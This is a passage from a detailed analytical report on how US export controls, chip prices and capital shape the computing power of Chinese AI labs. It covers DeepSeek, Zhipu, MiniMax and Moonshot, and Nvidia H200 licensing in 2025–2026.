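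V3 matched the Hopper generation, which fits DeepSeek's statement that it used H800s. V4-Flash matched Blackwell chips with 148 cores (the B200 or B300), and V4-Pro matched Blackwell chips with 152 cores (the GB200 or GB300). With so many combinations, chance alone should produce a best match of about 8 sigma (a measure of distance from random variation). The best matches for the study's six Blackwell models, which come from four Chinese companies, ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

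The match shows which type of chip created the model's starting values. A lab would normally continue training on the same machines, but the researchers accept that they have not proved that this happened. They also cannot tell whether the chips were in China or in a rented data centre abroad, so the match does not confirm the official's claim about Inner Mongolia or prove that DeepSeek broke any rule.

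They estimate that V4-Flash needed 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwells for six to eight weeks, and V4-Pro 2,000 to 2,500 for two to three months. The margins of error are wide, from 750 to 6,000 chips for V4-Pro. These estimates partly support The Information's report. About 2,000 B200s would have been plenty for V4-Flash, but V4-Pro shows signs of having been trained on a different chip. If DeepSeek did have the B200s, it must also have had access to other Blackwells, whether smuggled or rented.

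DeepSeek's December denial is hard to reconcile with this evidence, unless it began training V4 afterwards. V4 runs on Huawei's Ascend chips, so the two companies did cooperate, but DeepSeek seems to have used the chips to serve the model rather than for the main training.

### What Liang has said about computing power

Liang has complained about the chip rules since before V3. In the 2024 interview he said that money had never been the difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". According to 凤凰网科技's report on the leaked 2026 transcript, DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the United States and was trying to catch up using a twentieth of the computing power. 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek內部交流會談話曝光 梁文鋒直指輝達「護城河正快速瓦解」* adds that he called resources the only gap with America.

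Liang was optimistic about Huawei's hardware. By the same account, Huawei had supplied 16,000 Ascend 950s so that DeepSeek could get the software working, and Liang expected to show within a year that Chinese chips had no software problem. He saw chip production as the only obstacle. OKDIARIO's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* reports his estimate that four 950s equal one Nvidia Blackwell chip, and notes that he did not specify the task. Two 950s have about as much computing power as one H100, and a B200 has 2.3 times as much as an H100, so a ratio of four or five to one follows from the data sheets alone and doesn't show how well the 950 performs in training.

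Liang also gave investors the example of a much larger model, with 800 billion active parameters, which he thought would take about 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 Ascend 950s to train. At half an H100 each, the Ascends come to 100,000 H100e, five times what he said DeepSeek had.

DeepSeek had just raised its first outside money, 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion), of which Liang himself put in 40 per cent, according to The Low Down, a newsletter from the consultancy Momentum Works. At the recent price of the 950DT, the Ascend version with fast memory, the whole sum would buy:

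50 billion yuan ÷ 250,000 yuan = 200,000 chips

That would cover the chips for his example but leave nothing for buildings or electricity. The purchase would also use up most of the 240,000 950DTs that Epoch AI, in an optimistic estimate, expected Huawei to make in 2026. Even with the money, DeepSeek could have bought that many only if Huawei had turned away nearly all its other customers.

Chips account for only part of the gap, however. When an investor asked about post-training, Liang said DeepSeek mainly lacked high-quality labelled data, and neither money nor chips could speed this up much. About half of the core researchers were labelling data at the time. He said Chinese labs had worked on it seriously for only half a year, while American labs had started much earlier.

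### Did the controls fail?

One interpretation of DeepSeek is that the controls failed, or even helped China by forcing its engineers to become efficient. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* uses V3 as evidence that controls cannot completely stop a country from building models near the frontier. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), Alvin Wang Graylin describes the shortage of computing power as a "managed condition" for Chinese labs, which cope with it partly by using more of their engineers' time.

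DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 chips, which the US allowed Nvidia to sell to China until October 2023. V3 therefore shows that the 2022 rule was too weak, but not whether the 2023 rule would work, because that rule did not affect chips already in China.

The claim that the controls led to DeepSeek's efficiency is partly right. DeepSeek developed DualPipe and the four-server limit to cope with slow links, and the H800's links were slow because of the US rule. But High-Flyer had chosen slow links in 2021 to save money, and the largest saving in V3 came from the mixture-of-experts design, which DeepSeek had already used in V2 and which American labs also use. Even without the controls, a company with cheap chips and a limited budget would have had good reason to develop most of these techniques.

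Supporters of the controls argue instead that DeepSeek relied on chips it bought before the rules blocked their sale and has been short of chips ever since. The dates are broadly consistent with this. The A100s came before any rule, but the H800s that trained V3 did not exist until after the first one. High-Flyer bought the H800s in the year between the two rules, as Tencent did. They cost about $90 million for 2,048, which was affordable for a fund that had spent 1 billion yuan on Firefly II.

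There is also good evidence that DeepSeek has been short of chips since then. In the sixteen months between V3 and V4, it reportedly failed to train on Ascends and, if the fingerprints are right, turned to chips it could not lawfully import. Saif Khan, a former White House official who favours strict controls, told Reuters that the use of smuggled Blackwells showed how few good chips China makes itself. His argument also applies to rented Blackwells.

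The shortage mostly slowed DeepSeek rather than stopping it. Unemployment Labs estimates that training V4-Pro took the equivalent of 4,600 to 5,750 H100s for two to three months. The 2,048 H800s that trained V3 could have done the same work in roughly five to eight months if DeepSeek had used them for nothing else, but it also needed H800s to serve customers and run experiments. Liang's 800-billion-parameter example would occupy those 2,048 chips for years.

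The second reading fits the record better, but it gives the controls too much credit if DeepSeek trained V4 on Blackwells. In that case, the controls made the chips harder to get but didn't stop DeepSeek from getting them. Critics could cite V4 as evidence that enforcement had gaps, and supporters could cite it as evidence that even a very efficient lab still needed the barred chips. How many months the controls delayed DeepSeek remains a guess, because nobody can observe how it would have developed with free access to Nvidia's products.

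### Could a later firm have done the same?

DeepSeek itself was founded after the first rules, so the date on which a company was registered mattered less than whether someone behind it already owned chips. A new firm without such a parent could still buy H20s until April 2025. To match the computing power of V3's cluster it would have needed:

2,048 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 13,700 H20s

At $12,000 to $16,000 each, those would have cost $160 million to $220 million, about twice the price of the H800s. The firm would also have had to coordinate nearly seven times as many chips. It would have been competing for them with the internet companies, which were trying to buy hundreds of thousands.

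On paper, renting chips would have been far cheaper than buying them. Anyone who could rent 2,048 H800s for two months could do V3's final run for the same $5.6 million, but by 2025 Tencent was keeping most of its Nvidia chips for itself rather than renting them out. A single run would not have been enough anyway. High-Flyer's cluster had given the team years of practice and a place to test ideas, including ones that failed. In its 2023 article on High-Flyer, 暗涌Waves judged that a company worth less than 1 billion yuan would find it hard to keep up.

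Later firms have one advantage that DeepSeek lacked, because DeepSeek has published V3's parameters and most of its methods. A newcomer can start from the finished model, or copy the training methods and skip many of the experiments behind them. That makes a model as good as V3 much cheaper to build than it was in 2024. But by the end of 2026 V3 was two years old, and a lab that wanted to compete with V4 needed chips as well as the published methods.

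## Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax: start-ups short of chips

DeepSeek's parent, a hedge fund, had bought Nvidia chips before the first export controls. Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot had no such parent, and none of them designs chips as Alibaba does, so they get computing power mainly by renting it. Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019, makes the GLM models and expects to sell mostly to businesses. MiniMax started in Shanghai in 2021 and earns most of its money from consumer apps, mainly the video generator Hailuo and the chat app Talkie. Moonshot started in Beijing in 2023 and makes the Kimi chatbot and the models behind it.

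Zhipu and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong a day apart in January 2026 and had to publish their costs to do so. Moonshot is still private, and outsiders know much less about its spending.

### What they spend on computing power

MiniMax trains its models on clusters it rents from other companies. In its pre-listing document, it reported the rental costs for training and inference separately.

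| $ million | 2023 | 2024 | January to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.5 | 30.5 | 53.4 |
| Rented computing for training | 47.2 | 140.6 | 142.4 |
| Rented computing for inference | 4.1 | 26.0 | 38.0 |
| Training computing as share of research and development costs | 68% | 74% | 79% |
| All rented computing as share of revenue | 1,483% | 546% | 338% |

In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax spent five times as much on computing power for training as on pay for its research staff. Its training costs were 38 per cent higher than in the same months of 2024, but they fell from 530 to 266.5 per cent of revenue because revenue nearly tripled. MiniMax attributes the lower ratio to more efficient training and greater scale.

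At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for an H800, the $142.4 million would have rented about 10,900 H800s around the clock for those nine months. It would also have paid for the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 about 25 times. MiniMax spent the money on language, video and speech models, and on experiments and tests as well as finished models, so the cost of one successful run is a poor guide to what a lab needs.

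Buying 10,900 chips at the H100's original price would have cost about $480 million. MiniMax held almost $1.1 billion in September 2025, according to Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public*. It could have afforded the chips, but they would have used more than two fifths of its cash, and buildings, electricity and staff would have cost extra.

Zhipu spends more. Its research and development costs rose from 84 million yuan in 2022 to 2.2 billion in 2024, seven times its revenue, according to GMT8 Press' *New stock news* (2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that they rose from $122.5 million in the first half of 2024 to $227.5 million in the first half of 2025. Caixin Global (2025) links Zhipu's loss of 2.36 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 to development costs, especially computing power. If computing took about the same share of research costs as at MiniMax,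 Zhipu spent roughly 1.2 billion yuan ($170 million) on it in those six months.

Zhipu lost 4.72 billion yuan in 2025 on revenue of 724 million, according to South China Morning Post's *Zhipu AI revenue jumps 132% in first post-IPO report, missing estimates* (2026). The company therefore depends on investors to pay for its computing power. It planned to spend 70 per cent of the money from its Hong Kong listing, or about $390 million of the $560 million it hoped to raise, on developing models over three years. At its early-2025 rate of spending, that would have lasted ten months. By June 2026 Zhipu was planning to raise another 15 billion yuan (about $2.2 billion) in Shanghai, according to Caixin Global (2026).

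### Zhipu on the Entity List

BIS put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025. According to WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), Zhipu was the only one of the five leading independent labs on a US restriction list in February 2025. The other four were DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and the Shanghai company StepFun.

The listing immediately excluded Zhipu from the rush for H20s, which other Chinese companies could still order until April. It also covered ordinary American goods that a data centre needs, such as servers and network equipment. When BIS eased its policy on the H200 in January 2026, the listing kept Zhipu from benefiting much.

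Renting chips reduced the listing's effect on Zhipu. The listing restricts goods that suppliers send to Zhipu, but a Chinese cloud company that already owned Nvidia chips could rent out time on them without sending Zhipu anything, and the rules did not clearly forbid this. A firm that relied on buying its own hardware would have lost much more.

Zhipu is the only notable lab that Hugging Face found mentioning Huawei's Ascend chips in its training documents. In January 2026, it said it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on Huawei hardware. That was an achievement, because moving training code from Nvidia's software to Huawei's takes a lot of work. But image models are usually much smaller than a company's main language model, so GLM-Image is weak evidence that Zhipu could train its largest GLM models the same way.

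MiniMax is the closest comparison for judging how much the BIS listing hurt Zhipu, because it is of similar size and sells in the same market but is not listed. Zhipu's revenue grew by 132 per cent in 2025 to $105 million, and MiniMax's by 159 per cent to $79 million, according to Taibo. Zhipu's research costs rose by 86 per cent in the first half of 2025, its first six months on the list, so the listing did not stop it from growing or spending.

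Spending is an imperfect measure of computing power, though. The listing may have raised Zhipu's cost for each unit of useful work, because Nvidia rentals were scarce or because adapting code to Ascends took labour. If so, part of that 86 per cent reflects higher costs instead of more computing power, and Zhipu's accounts don't separate the two. The listing may even have helped Zhipu sell to state-backed customers, whom Beijing presses to use Chinese chips.

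### Limits on users and higher prices

In June 2024 Moonshot, then valued at $3 billion, was warning users of its chatbot that it might not have enough computing power at peak hours, according to a report by The Information cited in *China's AI companies are reportedly rationing the use of their services* (Lim, 2024). Much larger companies were rationing too. The video platform Kuaishou limited the number of people who could test its video generator, and Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance told corporate customers with heavy needs to wait in line.

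An internet group could make outside customers wait while it kept its own products running. Moonshot had mainly its own users to disappoint.

By 2026 the start-ups had enough paying customers to ration computing power by price. Zhipu and MiniMax both raised their prices for companies that use their models through an API (a connection that lets a customer's software send requests to the model). Caixin Global attributes the increases to strong demand and limited computing capacity. In January 2026 Zhipu had also limited daily sales of its subscription for programmers because it was short of computing power. Raising prices has an advantage over making customers queue, because those who stay help pay for more capacity.

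MiniMax shifts rented chips between training and inference as its needs change, so a busy day for its apps can leave less for its researchers. Inference took 8 per cent of its computing bill in 2023 and 21 per cent in the first nine months of 2025. Some of this work pays much better than the rest:

- API and other business services: $3.27 of revenue for each dollar of direct cost
- consumer apps: $1.05 of revenue for each dollar of direct cost

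These costs are mostly for rented computing power, with some app-store commissions. On these figures, a company short of chips would benefit from giving business customers priority over app users, even though the apps bring in more than twice as much revenue.

### Moonshot and Kimi K3

Moonshot's engineers said in an online question session in late 2025 that they trained on H800s and had fewer chips than American labs. Moonshot started in 2023, and Nvidia could sell H800s to China only until October of that year. So the company either bought its chips very early or, more likely, used chips that someone else had bought.

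Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the model came close to the leading American ones. Three months earlier Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, had told Congress that China's best models trailed the American frontier by several months or more. K3 is good evidence against the simple view that export controls make a lab with no old chip stockpile and no chip division fall steadily further behind.

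Chan's testimony gives four explanations for how Chinese labs stay close: more efficient models, smuggled chips, chips rented abroad, and distillation (training a model on the output of a stronger one). For Moonshot, the evidence is most direct for efficiency, because the company has published some of its methods.

One method is to store each parameter in 4 bits instead of 8. A trillion parameters then take up 500 gigabytes instead of 1,000, and fit on 6 of Nvidia's H20s instead of 11. The chips also read half as much data for each token they generate. Rounding the parameters so coarsely can make a model less accurate. Moonshot built the 4-bit format into an earlier model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, from the start, which usually reduces accuracy less than compressing a finished model.

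Another method reduces the computation needed for long documents. A standard language model compares each new token with every earlier one, so a document ten times as long takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. Moonshot has developed a design in which many layers instead keep a running summary of fixed size, so the work in those layers grows only tenfold. Chan reports that the design can handle up to a million tokens with far less computation and memory. Zhipu has adopted a related technique from DeepSeek, which compares each token with only a selection of earlier ones.

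Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, may also have helped. It is attractive to a lab short of chips because the stronger model's developer has already done much of the computation behind each answer. The American lab Anthropic has accused several Chinese labs of collecting its models' answers on a large scale, and Chan names DeepSeek among them. He thinks that distillation can improve a model only up to a point and that the labs' published research includes real innovations.

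None of this settles which chips Moonshot used to train K3, nor does Alibaba's use of its M890s to run the model for customers. Unemployment Labs found traces of barred Blackwell chips in models from four Chinese companies, so several labs evidently had access to them. If Moonshot trained K3 on rented or smuggled Blackwells, the model would be evidence that the controls leaked. If it used H800s, K3 would show how much more a skilled team can get out of old chips. The controls did not stop Moonshot from building K3 in either case, but the policy lesson would be different.

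K3 is also a poor guide to start-ups in general, because Moonshot is one of the survivors. WireScreen chose its five labs because they had moved ahead of the other independent developers since 2023. Investor Kai-Fu Lee's company, 01.AI, is not among them, although Lee appeared on a list of China's leading model builders in early 2025. A lab that gives up large models for lack of chips has none to compare with American models, so judging the controls by the best Chinese start-up understates their effect.

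### Investors who are also landlords

Alibaba is MiniMax's largest outside shareholder, one of its landlords and, through Qwen, one of its competitors. It owned 13.7 per cent of MiniMax before the Hong Kong listing and about 11.4 per cent in August 2026, after MiniMax had issued new shares. Because of the stake, Hong Kong's rules require MiniMax to disclose what it pays Alibaba and to set a yearly ceiling, which the other shareholders must approve. The figures come from MiniMax's *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026):

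| $ million | Paid to Alibaba Cloud | Old ceiling | New ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3.1 | | |
| 2024 | 10.0 | | |
| 2025 | 75.9 | | |
| 2026 | 75.6 (first half) | 115 | 300 |
| 2027 | | 125 | 400 |
| 2028 | | 135 | 500 |

Alibaba received only about 6 per cent of what MiniMax spent on rented computing power in 2024. That share grew quickly in 2025, though other providers still accounted for more than half.

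MiniMax asked for the higher ceilings after raising about HK$16 billion ($2 billion) in July 2026 from new shares and convertible bonds. It intends to spend about $1.62 billion of this on computing infrastructure and model development by the end of 2027, or $92.6 million a month. That would come on top of existing research costs, which averaged $21 million a month in 2025. MiniMax used Alibaba's 30 per cent share of its 2025 research costs as a reference, and its reasoning appears to run roughly like this:

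- spending at the pace of early 2026: 2 × $75.6 million = $151 million
- Alibaba's share of the new money: 30% × $92.6 million × 5.5 months = $153 million
- total for 2026: $304 million, close to the new ceiling of $300 million

A ceiling limits what MiniMax may pay but does not reserve any chips. MiniMax says it pays Alibaba's standard rates and compares them with offers from at least two other suppliers, so the stake brings no declared discount. The stake may still help MiniMax get chips sooner.

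Alibaba also paid MiniMax $0.5 million to use its models in the first half of 2026, while MiniMax paid Alibaba 150 times as much.

MiniMax has some ways to limit its dependence. It earned 73 per cent of its revenue outside mainland China in the first nine months of 2025, so it has good reason to rent computing power near its foreign users, although the size threshold in the US rule of November 2026 now matters for any such contract. Alibaba also cannot outvote the founder, Yan Junjie, who controlled 72.1 per cent of the votes at the listing through shares with extra voting rights, according to WireScreen. Alibaba's influence comes mainly from owning chips that MiniMax needs.

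A cloud company can also pay for a stake in a start-up with computing time, as Alibaba reportedly did for part of its stake in Moonshot. Suppose a start-up sells $100 million of shares and takes half the payment as cloud credits. At the payback time and working life that Alibaba gives for its AI servers, $50 million of credits would tie up about $30 million worth of those servers. The investor gets the shares at a discount and can count the start-up's use of the credits as cloud sales. The start-up gets access to chips that cash alone might not secure, but has to spend half of its funding with one supplier, at that supplier's prices.

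Alibaba's stake in Moonshot is uncertain. WireScreen found reports ranging from the mid-teens to 36 per cent, none of which the company has confirmed.

Tencent has invested in all five labs, directly or through investment vehicles, and Alibaba in three. Both groups also develop competing models. Small stakes in competitors are a sensible hedge in case their own models lose, and they build relationships with future cloud customers. The labs gain cash and credibility, but Tencent's investment did not necessarily bring chips, because Tencent rented out few of them until 2026. According to WireScreen, DeepSeek accepted money from Tencent and others only on terms that gave those investors no votes. It could do so because its founder was rich, whereas a lab that depends on a cloud company for chips has less room to bargain.

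Chinese government bodies also own part of Moonshot indirectly, though none appears on the share register of its Beijing operating company. WireScreen traced the investors behind each registered shareholder and found that eighteen government bodies hold 18.1 per cent. The national pension fund has the largest share, at 7.4 per cent, and the Shenzhen finance bureau has 2.7 per cent. These are shares in the operating company, not the wider group, and an official body that invests through someone else's fund does not normally vote on how the company is run.

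State money can make a start-up less dependent on the internet groups, but it also carries a risk in Washington. WireScreen traces 1.3 per cent of Moonshot's Beijing company to SASAC, the state body whose alleged tie to Alibaba helped put Alibaba on the Pentagon's list. The connection is weak, but US officials who wanted to list Moonshot could cite it.

### Too few chips or too little money?

Chan told Congress that Chinese start-ups have less computing power than their American competitors for three reasons: the export controls, the weakness and scarcity of Chinese chips, and far less access to capital. He did not measure how much each one matters. A rough calculation is possible using MiniMax's $1.62 billion. Suppose the company spent all of it on chips, with nothing left for salaries or buildings:

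- at the H100's original price of $44,000: about 37,000 H100e
- at the recent price of Huawei's Ascend 950DT, about $74,000 per H100e: about 22,000 H100e
- the American data centre Colossus 2, for comparison: about 1.2 million H100e

Having to buy Chinese chips would reduce the computing power MiniMax could buy by about 40 per cent. The true loss is probably larger, because a company free to choose would buy Blackwells. If Blackwells gave twice as much computing power per dollar as the H100 originally did, MiniMax could have 74,000 H100e and would lose 70 per cent by buying Ascends instead. Even 74,000 H100e would be only about 6 per cent of Colossus 2's computing power. Lack of money therefore explains most of the gap between MiniMax and the largest American companies, and the controls greatly reduce the computing power its money can buy. Chan puts the planned 2026 spending of Alphabet,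 Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion, about 400 times what MiniMax has set aside to the end of 2027.

The price rises of 2026 are a sign that chips had become the tighter limit, at least for inference. A company that earns more than $3 for each dollar it spends on serving business customers has good reason to rent more chips before it raises prices and risks losing those customers. Zhipu and MiniMax raised prices instead, which suggests that extra capacity was hard to find or had become much more expensive. Both were also making heavy losses, so they may simply have charged what customers were willing to pay. By August MiniMax expected to be able to rent far more capacity from Alibaba, so the shortage may have eased somewhat for a firm with fresh money.

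Money doesn't solve the problem completely. Tencent's capital spending fell in 2025 because it could not get enough chips. But unlike the start-ups, Tencent had money while the chips were still on sale. In 2023 MiniMax spent $51 million on all its rented computing power, while buying a cluster like the one that trained V3 would have cost about $90 million. The HK$16 billion that MiniMax raised in July 2026 would have paid for more than twenty such clusters, but by then Nvidia had been barred from selling H800s to China for almost three years.

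## The H200 licences: two governments choose the buyers

In 2026 Chinese companies could again lawfully buy a powerful Nvidia chip, the H200, if the US Commerce Department licensed the sale and China's planning agency allowed the import. The US licensed hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, many of them for the largest internet companies. China let in far fewer, and Nvidia stopped deliveries in November after only about four months.

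### The US decision and its terms

President Trump announced the sales on 8 December 2025. The US government would take 25 per cent of the sales, and Nvidia's American rivals AMD and Intel would get similar permission, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump’s green light for Nvidia chip sales to China* (2025). Blackwell chips and the upcoming Rubin generation stayed barred. Trump said he had told China's leader, Xi Jinping, and that Xi "responded positively", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump approves sale of advanced Nvidia AI chips to approved Chinese customers* (2025). Chinese officials were much more reserved over the next seven months.

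BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced the licence terms for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips on 13 January. The maker must report how many of the same chips it has shipped to US customers and certify that US supply is sufficient. The Chinese buyer must show that it has adequate security procedures and will not use the chips for military purposes. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a vendor's summary of the rule, also lists independent testing and a 50 per cent volume cap. The cap presumably limits sales to China to half the number shipped to US customers, since BIS asks for that number.

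The US government collects its 25 per cent as an import duty. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States, pay the duty, and then export them to China, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The detour probably exists because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. It also lets American officials inspect the chips, which later worried Beijing.

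Nvidia and AMD applied for the licences and named the customers. A Chinese company therefore needed Nvidia, AMD or a distributor to put its name forward before either government considered it.

### Beijing's approvals and second thoughts

In late January Reuters reported that China had authorised ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to import a combined total of more than 400,000 H200s, with other companies on a waiting list. By then Chinese companies had ordered more than two million. One source in the report, as relayed by The Decoder's *China greenlights 400,000 Nvidia H200 chip imports for tech giants*, said the conditions were too restrictive and customers were not placing orders. Officials had earlier discussed making companies buy a quota of Chinese chips before they could import foreign ones.

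DeepSeek also had preliminary approval from Beijing, according to *Nvidia cracks Beijing’s nod for H200 chip sales* (Freifeld, Cherney and Mo, 2026). DeepSeek is the only start-up lab mentioned in these reports of Chinese approvals.

Several announcements followed before any chips shipped. The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports* reports that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors on 25 February that Washington had licensed "small amounts" but that the company did not know whether China would allow any imports. In March Huang said that Nvidia had licences for many Chinese customers and was restarting production. A source told Freifeld and colleagues that Beijing had now also approved many customers. A source at a Chinese company knew only that Nvidia had invited the company to order.

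By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy H200s, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the retailer JD.com, along with distributors such as Lenovo and Foxconn. Each could buy up to 75,000 chips. Nvidia had not yet delivered any, because the companies had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, which summarises Reuters' reporting.

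Reuters' sources attributed the guidance to unspecified changes on the American side. Chinese officials reportedly also feared that chips passing through the United States could carry hidden vulnerabilities. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate hearing in April that the Chinese government was "trying to keep their investment focused on their own domestic industry" (Quartz, 2026). The security and industrial motives are hard to separate, because warning companies about tampering also shifts orders to Chinese chipmakers.

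### Who held licences by May

On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to release licence data, the fullest public record of the buyers. Between December 2025 and 11 May 2026, companies sought permission to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868. The table combines the committee's figures, as reported in the press, with the split between the two makers in Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) and the application figures in Caixin's *美国接受中企340万颗芯片出口申请 仅批87.9万大量未出货* (2026).

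| Buyer | Chips sought | Chips approved | Maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | no figure | about 150,000 | half Nvidia, half AMD |
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 | half Nvidia, half AMD |
| Didi | no figure | 99,780 | 24,780 Nvidia, 75,000 AMD |
| Alibaba | 948,950 | 75,000 | Nvidia |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 | no split |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 | no split |
| All others (by subtraction) | no figure | about 358,000 | no split |
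| Total | 3.4 million | 879,868 | |

The three internet groups received 375,000 of the approvals, or 43 per cent. Didi, a ride-hailing company that also develops self-driving cars, got more than Alibaba. JD.com and the distributors must account for much of the remaining 358,000, but press accounts of the release do not break that figure down, so it is only an upper limit on what resellers received. The accounts also do not name any start-up lab as an approved buyer. A lab could have bought through a distributor, but Zhipu would still have been subject to Entity List restrictions.

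About 2.5 million of the chips that companies sought had not been approved by 11 May. That figure includes refusals, reduced quantities and applications still under review. Alibaba accounts for 874,000 of them, probably because it ran into the limit of 75,000 chips per buyer. Tencent and ByteDance each got twice that number by splitting their purchases between Nvidia and AMD, so the limit seems to have applied to each maker separately. Distributors may also have filed overlapping applications for the same customer, in which case the 3.4 million overstates demand.

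Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon took the overall approval rate of about one in four as evidence that Commerce was not approving everything "willy nilly" (Inquisitr, *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China*, 2026). But Tencent, Baidu and BYD got every chip they asked for. Among buyers whose requests are known, Commerce limited quantities in one case and refused nobody.

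Chris McGuire, the former US official whose forecasts of Huawei's output appear above, called it "astonishing" that companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies received over 30 per cent of the chips. The share is right for approvals:

(150,000 + 75,000 + 43,000 + 4,000) ÷ 879,868 ≈ 31%

None of those chips had shipped by 11 May, however. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that only Tencent was formally on the list when Commerce approved the licences. Tencent's share is 17 per cent. Commerce had some warning about the other three, because the Pentagon had briefly posted their names in February.

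The approved assemblers, which build chips into servers for other companies, are a more serious problem for the department. One, New Matrix, passed the national security review although it was less than two years old and its listed Beijing office was empty. New York Times reporters found that its owners had ties to an investment fund on a US trade blacklist, according to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026). Another approved firm, Maginfra, also had an empty office. The committee's records show that every Nvidia and AMD application listed the risk of diversion as low.

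In April Nvidia also applied to sell more than 40,000 H200s to New Century Lettall Data Service, a company with ties to Megaspeed, which US authorities are investigating for possible chip smuggling. According to Dhar, in *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military*, Nvidia says it never shipped any H200s to New Century Lettall. The Commerce Department told the paper that several agencies take part in each licensing decision and that it follows national security rules closely.

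So having a seller willing to apply for a licence mattered more than a good reputation in Washington. Little-known intermediaries found such sellers, as did the largest internet companies, including one on the Pentagon's list.

### The first deliveries

In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House committee that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far, according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*. Washington was still adding buyers, including a unit of the telecoms manufacturer ZTE. By then Beijing was preparing to allow limited purchases. According to analysts cited in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026), the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" in the country's AI industry.

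ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by mid-August, according to a Financial Times report cited in Goel's *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*. The Financial Times also reported that a few other groups might soon get similar batches. The two deliveries together made up about 5 per cent of the 400,000 chips that Beijing had reportedly authorised in January.

Each purchase needed separate approval from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, an arrangement also described in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By then, according to the Financial Times, Washington had cleared the largest groups to buy up to 100,000 H200s each. It is unclear why this is higher than the earlier limit of 75,000, though Washington may have raised it. Beijing told the companies to hold most of their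 allowance outside the mainland so that Chinese data centres would keep buying Chinese chips.

This instruction was hard to follow because BIS still presumed it would refuse licences for H200s going to Chinese companies' sites in other countries. Hong Kong was the obvious place that suited both governments, since it lies outside the mainland's customs border but BIS has treated it as part of China since 2020. Regulators told companies they could use the chips there.

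But Hong Kong has little spare data-centre space or electricity. One company's remaining 90,000 H200s would need about 126 megawatts, by the rule of thumb that a data centre draws twice as much power as its chips.

### What 10,000 H200s can train

An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent (H100e), so each batch came to 10,000 H100e. A batch was 13 per cent of a 75,000-chip allowance, or 10 per cent of a 100,000-chip one, but it was still a large addition for a Chinese company. Tencent's reported purchase of 20,000 H20s from ByteDance in 2025 came to about 3,000 H100e, and DeepSeek's whole stock was about 20,000 H100e if Liang's leaked figure is right.

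If the chips ran at the 35 per cent of peak speed that DeepSeek achieved with V3, a 90-day run would perform:

10,000 × 989 trillion operations a second × 0.35 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations

That is about eight times the computation that went into V3. The next table shows how long it would take to repeat some known training runs if every chip worked only on that run. The V4-Pro figures use Unemployment Labs' rough estimate of the chips that model needed.

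| Training run | 10,000 H200s | 75,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | 12 days | 1.5 days |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 4 months | 17 days |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | 4 to 8 weeks | 4 to 7 days |

The figures in the last column are optimistic, because a larger cluster loses more time to communication and failed parts. Even so, a company with its full allowance in one place could have trained a model far larger than V4-Pro within a few months. A company with a single batch could train a model like V4-Pro in reasonable time, but would struggle with a model ten times bigger.

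A batch of 10,000 therefore suited Beijing's stated purpose, because it was enough for a leading company to keep training competitive models but too small to replace Chinese chips in inference, which requires far more chips.

### The argument over the sales

The administration's main argument, made by David Sacks, who led White House policy on AI, was that Chinese companies that can buy good American chips have less reason to help Huawei and other Chinese designers catch up. Sacks had said at an event in January 2025 that if Huawei's chips were everywhere in five years, "that means we lost". Trump also promised American jobs and money for taxpayers. Nvidia said that having the Commerce Department vet the customers balanced business and security.

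Officials also appear to have thought that Huawei was already close behind, which would make selling the H200 less harmful. They had judged Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system to be as good as Nvidia's NVL72, which uses Blackwell chips, according to a news report quoted in a letter from John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (House Select Committee on China, 2025). But Huawei's system uses 384 chips and Nvidia's uses 72, so Huawei needed more than five chips for each of Nvidia's, and it has far fewer to spare.

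Moolenaar replied that total computing power matters more than a chip's theoretical efficiency. He also argued that Huawei's gains came from a chip it had obtained illegally through shell companies, and that its next chip would be weaker if it relied on Chinese factories, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*. He was right about the next chip, the Ascend 950.

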